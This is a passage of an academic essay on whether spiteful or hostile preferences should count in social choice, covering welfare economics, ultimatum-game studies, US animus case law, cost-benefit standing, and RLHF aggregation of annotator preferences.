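*u*₁ = *x*₁ − 1.5*x*₂ and *u*₂ = *x*₂ − 1.5*x*₁.

| Goods of each farmer | Raw utility of each | Laundered utility of each |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (10, 10) | −5 | 10 |

Both farmers prefer having nothing to having 10 units each, so applying the Pareto principle to their raw preferences means ruining them both. Laundering is simple here because each farmer's motives are separate terms in a sum, so the official can drop the term for the other farmer's goods. Both laundered rankings then put (10, 10) above (0, 0), and the Pareto principle rules out ruining the farmers.

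The two versions of the principle would agree if the farmers resented each other less. If each put a weight of *k* on the other's goods instead of 1.5, his utility from (10, 10) would be 10(1 − *k*), so he would prefer ruin only if *k* were greater than 1. The farmers also agree on ruin only if their shares are fairly equal, because a farmer with more than 12 of the 20 units would rather keep them. A utilitarian who counts raw utilities would favour ruin even then, because the two utilities add up to −0.5(*x*₁ + *x*₂), so every unit of goods lowers the total no matter who gets it.

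One reason to accept the Pareto principle is that a group should be free to do what all its members want. This supports the raw version, since an official who stops the farmers from burning both barns overrules them both. Kaplow and Shavell's theorem implies that rules which discount spite will sometimes overrule everyone in this way. Goodin's idea of mutual forbearance does not justify the official's intervention, because the two factions in the festival example each gained by agreeing to ignore their spite, whereas the farmers would each end up with −5 instead of 0.

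Another reason is that an outcome must be better if it is better for everyone. According to Blackorby and colleagues, economists who apply Pareto indifference to preferences intend those preferences to stand in for well-being. So it matters what the figure of −5 measures. If the sight of a full barn next door makes each farmer so miserable that his own goods cannot make up for it, both might be better off with nothing. But if the figure only records what each would choose, each loses 10 units of goods and gains nothing in his own life, so their preferences are poor evidence of their well-being and the laundered version comes closer to the principle's purpose.

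The laundered version is therefore easier to justify when the spite is cold. It is also easier to justify when the spite is likely to fade, because the barns will still be gone after the farmers calm down. When the misery is real and permanent, an official who forbids the burning makes both farmers worse off. She could defend the ban by appealing to an ideal of how neighbours should live, but not by saying it is good for them.

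Real farmers also have children and labourers who would go hungry. The economic study *Fair Social Ordering, Egalitarianism, and Animal Welfare* limits the Pareto principle for a similar reason. In its model, people consume a private good and share a public good that represents the welfare of other species. No ranking in this model can be egalitarian among humans and respect their unanimous preferences in every case. One solution is to respect those preferences only when doing so does not reduce the welfare of other species. A similar limit would protect the labourers, who are not party to the farmers' agreement, but it gives no reason to protect the farmers from each other.

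### Why Arrow's theorem still applies

After preferences are laundered, a rule still has to combine the resulting rankings. If these can take any form, Arrow's theorem applies to them as it does to raw rankings. Three kind councillors, each thinking only of the people who need help most, might rank a nursery, a clinic and a library in the same circular pattern as Arrow's voters on disarmament and war. Their majority preferences would be inconsistent even though none of them has malicious preferences to launder.

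Majority preferences can form a cycle even if the official removes every preference about other people. Suppose three people who each care only about their own bread are dividing 12 loaves. Two of them prefer (6, 6, 0) to (5, 0, 7), two prefer (5, 0, 7) to (0, 7, 5), and two prefer (0, 7, 5) to (6, 6, 0). Removing preferences can also create a cycle. If the three councillors had all put the nursery first because it would replace a hostel they hated, they would have agreed until the official removed the hatred.

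Reasons could help with Arrow's problem if a rule also compared them across people, for example by putting one person's hunger ahead of another's wish for a better view. Comparisons between people are a known way around the theorem. But laundering only decides which of a person's reasons count, so the official would need a separate argument for ranking one person's reasons above another's.

Fleurbaey and Maniquet (2007), in *Fair social orderings*, avoid Arrow's result without comparing utilities. They study the division of private goods and let the social ranking depend on the shape of people's indifference curves. An indifference curve joins all the bundles of goods that a person likes equally, so a rule can use it to find a standard bundle that she would like just as much as what she has, and then compare her standard bundle with other people's. This requires using her opinion of bundles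 that are not up for decision, which Arrow's condition on pairs does not allow.

### Fair shares for people who care about others

Economists have since extended this approach to people who care about what others have. *Fairness and unequal productive skills among other-regarding individuals* (Calo-Blanco, 2022) describes a disagreement about how to use such preferences. Decerf and Van der Linden argued in 2016 that only efficiency principles, such as the Pareto principle, should take them into account, because society might reward people for being antisocial if fairness principles did so too. Calo-Blanco lets these preferences affect fairness as well, as Treibich did in 2019 in a model where people care about average consumption.

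In Calo-Blanco's model, people work, consume and differ in how much they can produce in an hour. He measures how well off someone is by the lowest productivity at which she would be as satisfied as she is now if she consumed the average amount. He shows that four principles lead society to give priority to whoever is worst off by this measure. The principles are strong Pareto, a preference for less inequality between people with the same tastes, a rule that equally skilled people need no redistribution when there are no outside effects, and a consistency condition for adding or removing people whose situation does not change.

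A simpler version without labour shows what this means for envy. Suppose a woman consumes *c*, average consumption is *a*, and her utility is *c* − *ka*, where *k* measures how much she minds the average. She would be just as satisfied if everybody, including her, consumed

*e* = (*c* − *ka*)/(1 − *k*).

Suppose a woman's consumption *c* is 6 and the average *a* is 10. If she doesn't care about the average, *e* is 6. If she is envious and *k* is 0.5, *e* falls to 2. If she is glad when others do well and *k* is −0.5, *e* rises to about 7.3. A society that helps the person with the lowest *e* would help the envious woman first and the generous one last, although all three consume the same. Like the division of the cake between Desdemona and Iago, this penalises kindness. However, envy doesn't always give someone priority. If the envious woman consumes 14, *e* is 18, so she counts as even better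 off than her consumption suggests.

Calo-Blanco mentions that Fleurbaey (2012), in *The importance of what people care about*, defends counting such feelings because a certain position in society may be part of someone's plan for her own life. On this view, a wish to keep up with the neighbours counts, but a wish for a particular group to fail, regardless of one's own position, does not. Decerf and Van der Linden also accept compensation in some cases, such as when social norms unfairly shape people's feelings about others. One example is a society in which women, but not men, suffer badly when their partner loses a job.

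When fairness principles ignore other-regarding preferences, the envious woman and the generous one have equal claims. But those preferences still enter through the Pareto principle, which would ruin the two farmers. The models avoid that result by assumption. Calo-Blanco assumes that everyone prefers having some consumption and some leisure to having no consumption, so his model excludes people like the farmers. Some other models assume that extra goods can always be divided in a way that makes everybody better off. That is impossible for the farmers, because extra goods always lower the sum of their utilities.

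People who care only about average consumption also cannot hate anyone in particular. If B loses 10 units and A gains them, the average stays the same, so a third person in the model is indifferent. The model also doesn't record why someone dislikes a high average. She may be envious, or may fear that richer neighbours will outbid her for a house. To use Goodin's information, these models would have to let people care about particular individuals and include something like Dietrich and List's account of people's reasons.

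## Whether motives can be known and honestly reported

To launder Leo's ranking, the official needed to know that Leo wanted B to suffer. In practice, officials see a vote, a letter or a survey answer, and several motives could have produced it. People who know how officials will use their answers may also lie about their motives.

### One choice, several motives

Suppose Anna offers Ben £2 out of £10 in the ultimatum game and he refuses, so neither gets anything. He may enjoy her loss of £8, or he may be unable to bear having less than she does. He may think unequal shares are wrong whoever gets the larger one. He may want to teach her to treat the next person better. If they are going to play again, he may refuse just because he expects a higher offer next time. His refusal costs Anna money and closes the gap between them, so it fits both spite and a dislike of inequality.

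A second choice can separate some of these motives. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other has no say.

| What the person cares about | As dictator | When offered £2 of £10 |
|---|---|---|
| Only his own money | Keeps everything | Accepts |
| Equal shares | Divides equally | Refuses |
| Others having less, as well as his own money | Keeps everything | Refuses |

It takes two choices to identify a spiteful player: whether they refuse low offers in the ultimatum game, and how they divide money in the dictator game. *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game* (Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues, 2014) compared these choices in two large experiments. In both, the people who refused low offers fell into two distinct groups. One group behaved fairly as dictators, and the researchers classed the other as spiteful.

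*Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment* describes a similar experiment with 453 participants, of whom 263 refused at least one offer of 500 yen or less. Participants could also pay to punish someone for treating a third person unfairly, and 144 of the 263 did. The researchers also scored everyone's pro-social behaviour, with zero as the average. Those who had refused a low offer averaged 0.04 and the rest averaged −0.03, a difference small enough to be chance. But the 144 who also punished on behalf of others averaged 0.35, which means the other 119 averaged about −0.33. Refusals alone therefore did not show how kind people were, because the two groups' scores cancelled each other out.

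The researchers call the 119 "spiteful punishers", but the evidence does not establish that they were spiteful. Someone may reject an insulting offer out of anger and see no reason to spend money on a stranger's quarrel. That person is less public-spirited than the 144, but may have no wish to hurt anyone who has not wronged them. To find malice, researchers need a situation without provocation, as in the joy-of-destruction game or the experiment in *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness* (Kimbrough and Reiss, 2012), where harming someone cost nothing and the victim could not detect it.

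Some refusals may have nothing to do with the other person. In *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children*, children could accept or reject unequal shares, either with a partner or alone. They rejected the smaller share more often when a partner would get the larger one, but they sometimes rejected it when alone too. A child who rejects it when alone can't be acting out of envy or spite, and is probably just disappointed. Eight- and nine-year-olds sometimes rejected the larger share as well, but only when a partner was present. Spite can't explain this either, since they gave up their own advantage.

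These methods work because researchers choose the options and participants have little to gain by disguising their motives, and neither is true when a council is deciding about a hostel.

### Why people would say "traffic"

Suppose 100 residents vote on whether to open a hostel, and they split as the voters did over the sect's meeting hall. Forty-five want the hostel, 30 oppose it because of traffic, and 25 oppose it out of hostility to the people who would live there. The hostel loses by 55 to 45 if every vote counts and wins by 45 to 30 if the council drops the hostile votes.

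The council can't see who is hostile, so it asks each opponent for a reason. A hostile resident loses her vote if she answers honestly, but she can keep it by saying "traffic", and she risks nothing by lying because nobody can check. If all 25 hostile residents say "traffic", the hostel loses by 55 to 45, as it would have if the council had never asked. Only 16 of them need to lie, since that gives the opponents 46 votes against 45.

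The council's question is therefore useless when everyone answers strategically, because all 55 opponents give the same answer. It is worse than useless when only some do, because hostile residents who won't lie lose their votes while those who will lie keep theirs. A filter on kindness has the same problem. If a committee ignored support that came from affection, Tom's relatives would have a reason to praise his playing instead of admitting that they love him.

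Economists have designed voting schemes that reward honesty about how strongly people want something. In one well-known scheme, each resident reports what the hostel would be worth to her in money, and anyone whose report changes the result pays a charge equal to the net loss it causes everyone else. She can't gain by exaggerating, because she might have to pay more than the result is worth to her. But her report shows only that she would pay, say, £50 to stop the hostel, and the charge is the same whether she dislikes the traffic or the tenants. If the council decided to count only losses from traffic, she would report the whole £50 as a loss from traffic.

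### Offering the hostel without the traffic

The council can learn more by changing the options. Suppose it offers to build the hostel with a separate entrance on a main road, so that no extra cars pass the residents' houses. The 30 who objected to traffic now have no reason to vote against it, but the 25 hostile residents still do. Opening a second post would similarly show which of Ruth's colleagues still want her to fail.

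Because the new offer deals with the legitimate complaint, the council may not even need to identify which residents are hostile. If the original supporters still vote in favour and the 30 residents worried about traffic abstain, the new plan passes by 45 to 25 with every hostile vote counted. If those 30 vote for it, it passes by 75 to 25. If 50 residents had been hostile and only five worried about traffic, the plan would still have failed, and the council would have had to decide what to do about the 50.

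The test can make decent objections look malicious. People who still object may have other reasons that they didn't mention the first time because one had seemed enough. They may worry about noise or the cost of the new entrance, or doubt that the council will ever build it. The test can also miss hostility. A resident who hates the tenants a little and traffic a lot may vote for the new plan because she wants its road improvements.

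Hostile residents can also adapt. Once the council has solved the traffic problem, they can complain about the drains, and then about parking. If they expect the test, they can start with a complaint that engineering can't fix, such as damage to "the character of the neighbourhood".

The offer also has to be genuine. If the council only asks how people would vote if there were no traffic, a hostile resident can say whatever helps her most, just as she could with her original answer. But if the entrance costs £300,000 and prevents £100,000 of harm from traffic, the council would be spending the other £200,000 mainly to learn about its residents' motives.

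Another test is to change the occupants while keeping the traffic the same. If the residents accept student accommodation that would bring just as many cars, their objection to the hostel can't be about traffic alone. Here too a hypothetical question is unreliable, because someone who sees its purpose can claim to oppose the student building as well. Records of earlier decisions are better evidence. If the town approved a student building on the same street five years ago, the residents who supported it did so before anyone was testing their motives.

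### How American courts look for hostility

US courts look into officials' motives despite these difficulties. In *The Dead End of Animus Doctrine*, Carpenter (2023) defines unconstitutional animus as government decision-making driven by malice against a group. He counts at least 35 federal cases with substantial claims of this kind in the decade after *United States v. Windsor*, the 2013 decision that struck down a federal law refusing to recognise same-sex marriages.

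Courts usually uphold a law if it is rationally related to a legitimate purpose. In *Department of Agriculture v. Moreno* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a bare desire to harm an unpopular group is not one. Congress had denied food stamps to households that included unrelated people. The government said this would prevent fraud, but other provisions already dealt with fraud, and the legislative history showed that the amendment was aimed at "hippie communes". The Court therefore had evidence that the rule fit its stated purpose poorly and that it had another purpose.

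*City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985) resembles the hostel example. A company wanted to open a group home for 13 people with intellectual disabilities in a Texas city. The city required a special permit, which the council refused by three votes to one. The trial court found that the city would have allowed the same home if its residents had not been disabled, but it accepted the city's concerns about safety, legal responsibility and the number of occupants. The Supreme Court asked whether the home threatened the city's interests in any way that the buildings already allowed there did not. Apartment blocks and boarding houses, which can be just as crowded, could open in the same area without a special permit. The Court found no rational basis for treating the home differently and concluded that the requirement appeared to rest on irrational prejudice.

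This is the test of changing the occupants, and the comparison came from the city's own zoning rules. The Court only had to see that the city's reasons, if sincere, would have applied to other buildings too, so it didn't need to know what any councillor was thinking.

In *Romer v. Evans* (1996), the motives at issue were those of Colorado's voters, who had amended the state constitution to stop any public body from protecting gay people against discrimination. Nobody could have questioned every voter, but the Supreme Court inferred hostility from the amendment's breadth, which went far beyond what was needed for the purposes the state offered, such as respecting the freedom of landlords with religious objections.

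In *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984), the custody case, the Florida judge had worried about how other people's prejudice would affect the child, and the Court didn't need to find that he was prejudiced himself. Chang quotes the Court's answer that private biases may be beyond the law's reach, but "the law cannot, directly or indirectly, give them effect". This rule is very like an input filter, and it applies even when officials don't share the prejudice and ignoring it does some harm.

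### What counts as evidence

In most cases, motives are less clear. In the Supreme Court case *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp* (1977), a developer wanted to build 190 homes for people on low and moderate incomes in a Chicago suburb. Only 27 of the suburb's 64,000 residents were black, compared with 40 per cent of the people in the Chicago area who would have qualified for the homes. At public meetings, some speakers discussed the "social issue" of bringing in housing that would probably be racially integrated. Many opponents said instead that the land had always been zoned for single-family houses, that their property would lose value, and that the village allowed apartments mainly as a buffer next to shops or factories, none of which were nearby.

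The Court held that an unequal effect on black people was not enough, and that challengers had to prove that a discriminatory purpose was a motivating factor. As evidence, they could use the size of the effect, the history of the decision, the events leading up to it, departures from normal procedure, and what the decision-makers said at the time. The village won because the lower courts had found no proof of a racial motive. It had adopted its buffer policy in 1962, nine years before the application, so it had not created the policy to block that application.

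As in the test that Goodin took from American courts, proof that hostility played a part shifts the burden to the officials, who must then show that they would have made the same decision without it. The legal scholar William Araiza (2025) argues in a court brief that this second step is how judges find out whether hostility affected the result. Shifting the burden is a sensible way to deal with mixed motives because the officials, who know most about how they reached the decision, have to answer the harder question.

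Later judgments have made the first step harder. *Presidential Speech and the Discrimination Paradox* (2026) argues that courts have weakened every kind of evidence on the list except explicit statements. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), for example, the Court found no intent to discriminate against women in a policy that favoured veterans for jobs, although 98 per cent of veterans were men. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), it gave little weight to history that was not reasonably recent. In *Abbott v. Perez* (2018), it accepted haste as the reason Texas legislators had followed unusual procedures when redrawing electoral districts.

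If courts rely mainly on statements, they will catch careless officials but miss those who have learned to cite an acceptable concern, such as traffic. Courts can still sometimes expose a false reason. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the government said it had added a citizenship question to the census because the Justice Department asked for one. The Court found that the Secretary of Commerce had asked the Justice Department to make the request. It held that a court could set the decision aside because the explanation was contrived, without establishing the real reason. Evidence of this kind often can't show more than that the stated reason was false, since people also lie to conceal motives that are embarrassing but not hateful.

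### Where the courts defer

Even open statements of motive may not be enough to overturn a policy when judges think the subject belongs to the executive. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), challengers argued that restrictions on entry to the United States came from hostility to Muslims, quoting the President calling the policy a "Muslim ban". The restrictions did not mention religion, and the government defended them on national security grounds. The Court acknowledged the statements but upheld the policy under a deferential standard. *Presidential Speech and the Discrimination Paradox* points out that this gives a president an incentive to tell supporters his real reasons while his subordinates give the courts neutral ones.

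The Supreme Court went further in *Mullin v. Doe* in June 2026. Temporary Protected Status lets people from dangerous countries live and work in the United States for a limited period. The Secretary of Homeland Security had ended it for Haiti, which affected about 350,000 people, according to Just Security. Some of them argued that race was one of the reasons. The President had said Haitians were "poisoning the blood" of the country and "probably have AIDS", and had asked why the United States took people from Haiti and Somalia instead of Norway and Sweden.

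The Court held by six votes to three that the claim was unlikely to succeed and refused to delay the decision while the case continued. It assumed for the sake of argument that *Arlington Heights* applied. Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that none of the statements was overtly racial and all expressed views that "could rest on race-neutral justifications". The administration had ended protection for all 13 countries whose status had come up for review, which suggested that it simply opposed the programme. The challengers replied that all 13 were mainly non-white. The majority answered that no test case had arisen, because Ukraine, the only European country with protected status, had not yet come up for review.

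Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that the majority had asked an "either/or" question when motives are usually "both/and". An administration can oppose the whole programme and also be more willing to end it for black people. Under *Arlington Heights*, race only has to be one motivating factor.

Kagan has the better argument about the evidence. Officials who opposed the programme everywhere would have ended it for all 13 countries, but so would officials who opposed it only for non-white people, at least on the challengers' description of those countries. The 13 decisions therefore don't show which motive the officials had. The statements are better evidence of motive, because someone indifferent to race is much less likely to contrast Haiti with Norway. The decisions would be more useful at the second step, where the government has to show that it would have done the same thing anyway. By treating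 them as an answer at the first step, the majority spared the government that burden.

### Whether a thief's gain has standing

Cost–benefit analysts have tried to decide which gains to count without investigating anyone's mind. They borrow the word "standing" from the courts, where it means the right to bring a case. Dale Whittington and Duncan MacRae raised the question of whose gains and losses an analyst should include in their 1986 paper, *The Issue of Standing in Cost-Benefit Analysis*.

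Suppose a stolen bicycle is worth £200 to its owner and £120 to the thief. Each theft causes a loss of £80 if the thief's gain counts and £200 if it doesn't. If guarded parking would cost a city £150 for each theft prevented, it is worth the cost only if the thief's gain is not counted.

The economist Richard Zerbe replied that legal rights settle many of these questions. The thief has no right to the bicycle, so the analyst does not have to count its value to him as a benefit. This is true whether he stole it to get to work or because he hates the owner, so nobody has to determine his motive. The same rule excludes a vandal's pleasure in scratching a car.

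An analyst who follows this rule should deny standing to the thief's gain, but not to the thief himself. If the guarded parking collapsed and broke his leg, his injury would count like anyone else's. Denying him standing would give his suffering no weight, which is what critics of malicious preferences want to prevent.

Legal rights are less helpful when people want to harm others by lawful means. The 60 people who wanted the waste depot in the east because they disliked the people there were not proposing to break any law. If an analyst asks what they would pay for the eastern site without finding out why, her figure will include the value of their spite. But if she tells them that spite doesn't count, they will give traffic as their reason instead.

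The rule is also no use when the law itself is in question. In a country that prohibits gay relationships, an analyst who counts only lawful satisfactions would ignore what gay couples would gain from a repeal and could still count other people's disgust. Stigler's suggestion about offenders' gains had the same defect. Defenders of the rule can say that cost–benefit analysis is meant for choosing bridges and parking schemes within an existing legal order. That is reasonable, but it leaves lawmakers to decide how to treat malicious preferences.

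### Objections to asking at all

Even a reliable method of discovering motives might do more harm than good. A woman may oppose a proposed hostel because a man who once lived in a similar place assaulted her. To show that she isn't simply hostile, she would have to tell the council about the assault. Voters have a secret ballot partly so that they don't have to explain their votes to officials.

A good reply is that the council can examine its own decision instead of its citizens' motives. Councillors use public power over other people, so they owe reasons for what they do. A comparison like the one in *Cleburne* needs only public records, which protects the woman's privacy. But this approach gives up part of what Goodin wanted, because it no longer examines the preferences that go into the decision.

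Taking away someone's vote because of her attitude to the tenants also raises a problem of freedom of conscience, since it penalizes her for her opinions. Harsanyi's answer is that only the hostile part of her personality is ignored. This is convincing when an economist leaves her spite out of an estimate of benefits, but much less so when the council discards her ballot, because a ballot is also her share of political power. There is therefore a good case for ignoring hostility when officials weigh benefits, but a very weak one for removing votes.

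Officials will also make mistakes, and these matter most when malice is rare. Suppose a method classifies 80 per cent of people correctly. With 25 hostile opponents and 30 worried about traffic, the council drops 20 of the hostile votes and wrongly drops 6 of the others. The hostel wins by 45 to 29, and it would also have won with perfect information. Now suppose only 5 of the 55 opponents are hostile. The council drops 4 hostile votes and 10 of the others, so most of the people it calls malicious are not. The hostel wins by 45 to 41, although it would have lost by 50 to 45 if the council had classified everyone correctly.

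Requiring strong proof of hostility reduces this kind of error but leaves more malice undetected. Courts can tolerate some mistakes because their decisions are often reversible. If a court strikes down a law that was passed for good reasons, legislators may be able to pass it again with a better record of those reasons. But hostile legislators can do the same. *Presidential Speech and the Discrimination Paradox* describes a case in which a federal appeals court held that re-enacting a law that took the vote from people convicted of certain crimes had cured its discriminatory purpose. The Supreme Court left that decision in place in 2023.

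The most serious danger is that officials will use the inquiry against their opponents. A council that wants the hostel has to relabel only 11 of the 55 opponents as hostile to win by 45 to 44. A council that opposes the hostel could discount the supporters by deciding that they want it only to annoy their wealthy neighbours. Even officials with no bad intentions may find it easier to see malice in people who disagree with them. Antonin Scalia's dissent in *Romer* accused the majority of something like this, arguing that it had mistaken the traditional moral view of Colorado's voters for spite.

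Defenders of judicial inquiry can answer that judges are independent of the council and act only when someone harmed by a decision brings a case. A court that finds hostility can cancel a measure that burdens a particular group, but its finding doesn't take away anyone's vote or give the government a new power over its critics. A council that sorted its own voters into honest and malicious would have none of these restraints.

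But independence doesn't make judges agree. In *Mullin v. Doe*, six justices read the President's remarks as compatible with a race-neutral policy, while three thought the remarks strongly indicated that race had played a part. Scalia's complaint lends support to the fear that officials will find malice everywhere, and Kagan's to the fear that they will overlook it. A right that forbids a clearly described kind of decision avoids both dangers, because nobody has to judge motives to apply it. When no such right is available, officials do better to start with the complaints they can check and fix, as the council did with the entrance, and to ask about hostility only if the decision still depends on it.

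## AI systems that learn from many people's preferences

A council can ask residents what they object to and then change its plans, but developers who train AI systems often have much less information, because their data may show only which of two answers somebody picked. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, first learns to predict text by training on a large collection of writing. Developers then adjust it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's choices between pairs of answers. These people, called annotators, often disagree, so the training has to combine their preferences into a single standard.

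### How choices become a reward

Halpern, Micha and colleagues describe the usual steps for training a language model on people's preferences in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026). An annotator reads a question and two possible answers and picks the better one. Developers fit a reward model to many such choices. It gives each answer a number, called its reward, which should predict which answers annotators pick. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

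Reward models commonly use a formula from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's work of 1952. If answers *a* and *b* have rewards *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*), the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers *a* is

*P*(*a* ≻ *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*))).

If two answers have equal rewards, the probability that an annotator picks *a* is one half. If the reward for *a* is higher by 1, the probability is 73 per cent. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the annotators' actual choices most likely. If there are only two answers and a share *p* of annotators picks *a*, the fitted reward for *a* minus that for the other answer is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

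Suppose a user asks where a town should house its homeless people. Answer *a* recommends the countryside and answer *b* recommends the town centre. In one group of 100 annotators, 75 pick *a* because they think the residents would be healthier there. In another group of 100, 75 pick *a* because they despise homeless people and don't want to see them. The fitted lead of *a* over *b* is ln(75/25), or about 1.1, in both cases. The language model learns only from the rewards, so it develops the same tendency to recommend the countryside whichever group the developers hired.

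The last step can also enlarge a majority. Suppose the model starts by giving each answer half the time. In an idealised version of the training that Halpern and colleagues analyse, the new odds of answer *a* are 3 to the power *β*, where *β* sets how strongly the training pushes the model towards higher reward. The model gives answer *a* 75 per cent of the time if *β* is 1, 90 per cent if *β* is 2 and 96 per cent if *β* is 3.

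With more than two answers, unlimited data and no restriction on the rewards, the reward model ranks answers by how often annotators prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative. This is the Borda count, a points-based voting rule that gives the baby to the wrong woman when applied to the story of Solomon. If the two women compared every pair of outcomes equally often, the fitted rewards would be about 0.76 for giving the baby to the rival, 0 for giving it to the mother and −0.76 for cutting it in two.

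Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours answers that no group strongly objects to. This gives some protection against contempt that only a minority feels, because most annotators will rank a contemptuous answer low. But a firm defence of an unpopular group may divide annotators just as much, and then it loses to a bland answer that offends nobody. Many developers also replace a split vote with the majority's choice before fitting the rewards, so a 51 per cent majority counts as much as a 99 per cent majority.

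Annotators do not always report what they want, however. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers typically ask them which answer is more helpful, harmless or truthful. An annotator who hates homeless people can still recognise that an answer is cruel. But if most annotators don't notice that a joke demeans a minority, they will call it harmless, and a system that learns from them will repeat it. This can happen even if no annotator is malicious, so screening out malicious annotators would not prevent it.

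### Proposals to ignore hostile preferences

The computer scientist Stuart Russell built his 2019 book *Human Compatible* around three principles, which he restates in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. A machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences as far as possible, it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and its evidence about them should ultimately come from human behaviour. Taken literally, the first principle requires the machine to serve a sadist's preferences along with everyone else's. In slides for a talk, posted on the Future of Life Institute's website (2019), Russell therefore describes people as "nasty" and proposes to "zero out" what he calls negative altruism, giving sadism, pride and envy as examples.

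In the village where sixty people like A and dislike B, this would have the same effect as Harsanyi's original exclusion: it would protect B but let A keep his advantage. Envy is a less obvious candidate for removal than sadism. According to a review of the book by the blogger TurnTrout, Russell would perhaps give envy less weight because positional goods are valuable only to those who have more than others, so not everyone can have them. That reason is about scarcity, so it would apply equally to a friendly wish to win a race.

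To remove the hostile part of a preference, a machine first has to identify it. Tan and colleagues mention models in which each person's utility includes weights on other people's utilities, where a negative weight could represent malice. But behaviour alone does not determine the weights. They cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that even a bias towards simple explanations cannot rule out absurd ones, such as the idea that people are trying to frustrate their own wishes. A machine therefore needs further assumptions about human psychology to interpret behaviour, and if those assumptions are wrong, it may remove the wrong preferences.

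*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) considers an AI that follows the preferences people would have if they were informed and reasoned well. This resembles Harsanyi's first correction and has the same weakness, since Gabriel finds that better information does little to remove unethical preferences. Developers may therefore still have to restrict what the AI does.

Tan and colleagues go further and reject the idea that AI should maximise anyone's combined preferences. They propose that people negotiate standards for each kind of system and treat preferences only as evidence of what people care about. In their account, a good assistant might try to dissuade a user who wants to hurt someone out of anger, and might refuse a direct request to do harm. This avoids much of the difficulty about motives, since an assistant can refuse to help Victor hurt Paul whether Victor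 is acting from hatred or for money.

Negotiation does not guarantee that the standards will protect everyone. Where people can't agree, Tan and colleagues suggest using norms that those people would hypothetically accept. Like Goodin's mutual forbearance, this may give a secure majority no reason to protect a minority. Tan and colleagues can answer that the standards must rest on grounds nobody could reasonably reject. That would protect the minority, but it would depend on a moral view about what is reasonable, which the majority may not share.

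### Counting only what happens to oneself

Developers could avoid deciding which preferences are hostile by leaving out all preferences about other people, as Dworkin proposed. Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, shows what would commit a society to doing this. His paper is economic theory and does not discuss AI. An outcome *x* specifies what happens to each person, and a person's utility has two parts:

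*uᵢ*(*x*) = *sᵢ*(*xᵢ*) + *oᵢ*(*x*₋ᵢ).

The first part depends on what happens to her and the second on what happens to everyone else. Mori derives this form by assuming that people rank gambles in the standard way and don't care whether their own luck is correlated with other people's. His main condition, individual sovereignty, is that if two gambles differ only in one person's prospects, society must rank them as that person does.

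Mori proves that a society which meets this condition, and which ranks gambles in the standard way, must rank all outcomes by a weighted sum of the first parts, with positive weights. Gambles extend the condition beyond choices that affect only one person. Since a person doesn't mind how her luck combines with other people's, society must be indifferent too, so the value of an improvement in her life can't depend on what happens to them. Affection and hostility can then change only the weights, and no amount of hostility can reduce anyone's weight to zero.

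Mori also proposes a way to choose the weights. Society's ratio between two people's weights is the geometric mean of the ratios that each person uses. Suppose A gives himself four times as much weight as B, B gives herself four times as much as A, and C gives A a million times as much as B. Society's ratio is the cube root of 4 × ¼ × 1,000,000, or 100. One unit for A then counts as much as 100 units for B, mostly because C cares so little about her. Mori assumes that everyone gives everyone else a positive weight, so the method has no answer if C wants B to suffer.

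A society that adopts individual sovereignty may have to overrule unanimous preferences, as Dworkin's filter did when it gave the book to the lewd man. But Mori cites a finding by Eden and Piacquadio that respecting unanimous preferences also has a serious drawback. In their model, a rule that always favours an increase in anybody's full utility depends almost entirely on people's preferences about others. It is therefore harder than it might seem to respect unanimity while giving meddling preferences little influence.

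Mori's result is hard to apply to RLHF for the simpler reason that an annotator who compares two answers about housing homeless people usually has no personal stake in the outcome. A rule that counted only her interest in her own life would discard nearly everything she told the developers, including her knowledge of what makes a hostel safe.

Another proposal keeps preferences about others but limits the harm they can do. For example, a change to a model might lower Paul's welfare by 10 units and please people who hate him. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a method that maximises the weighted average of people's welfare, with one limit for each participant: the average for everyone else must not fall more than a set amount below its level under some reference system.

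| Who gains | Total change | Total change without one hater |
|---|---|---|
| One hater gains 12 | 2 | −10 |
| Fifteen haters gain 1 each | 5 | 4 |

In the first case, the limit blocks the change unless developers allow a fall of 10 units, so it is a good safeguard against a single person with very strong malice. It does nothing in the second case, because whichever hater the calculation leaves out, the other 14 count among the people it is meant to protect, and their gains outweigh Paul's loss. The same paper's welfare floor, which gives more influence over the model to people it harms, would help Paul much more against a crowd.

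### Asking people why

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that asking people to choose between two answers does not capture the conditions they attach to their wishes, such as that an AI should never do something or should do it only on request. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that annotators may disagree because of their principles, the context or personal quirks, and that training compresses all of this into one reward model or policy. Halpern and colleagues confirm that most of the methods they survey use only the share of annotators who prefer one answer to another. Developers who want to know annotators' motives therefore have to collect additional information.

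Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, suggest letting annotators explain their views in their own words. A language model would read each comment and estimate how the annotator would rate every answer. Developers would then combine the estimated ratings with a rule they had chosen openly, instead of leaving the reward model to combine them. If an annotator wrote that homeless people disgusted her, the model would have evidence of her motive. But in their sketched design it passes on only the ratings, so her disgust would count the same as another annotator's concern for residents' health. To treat the two differently, developers would have to add a second output for hostility and decide how to use it.

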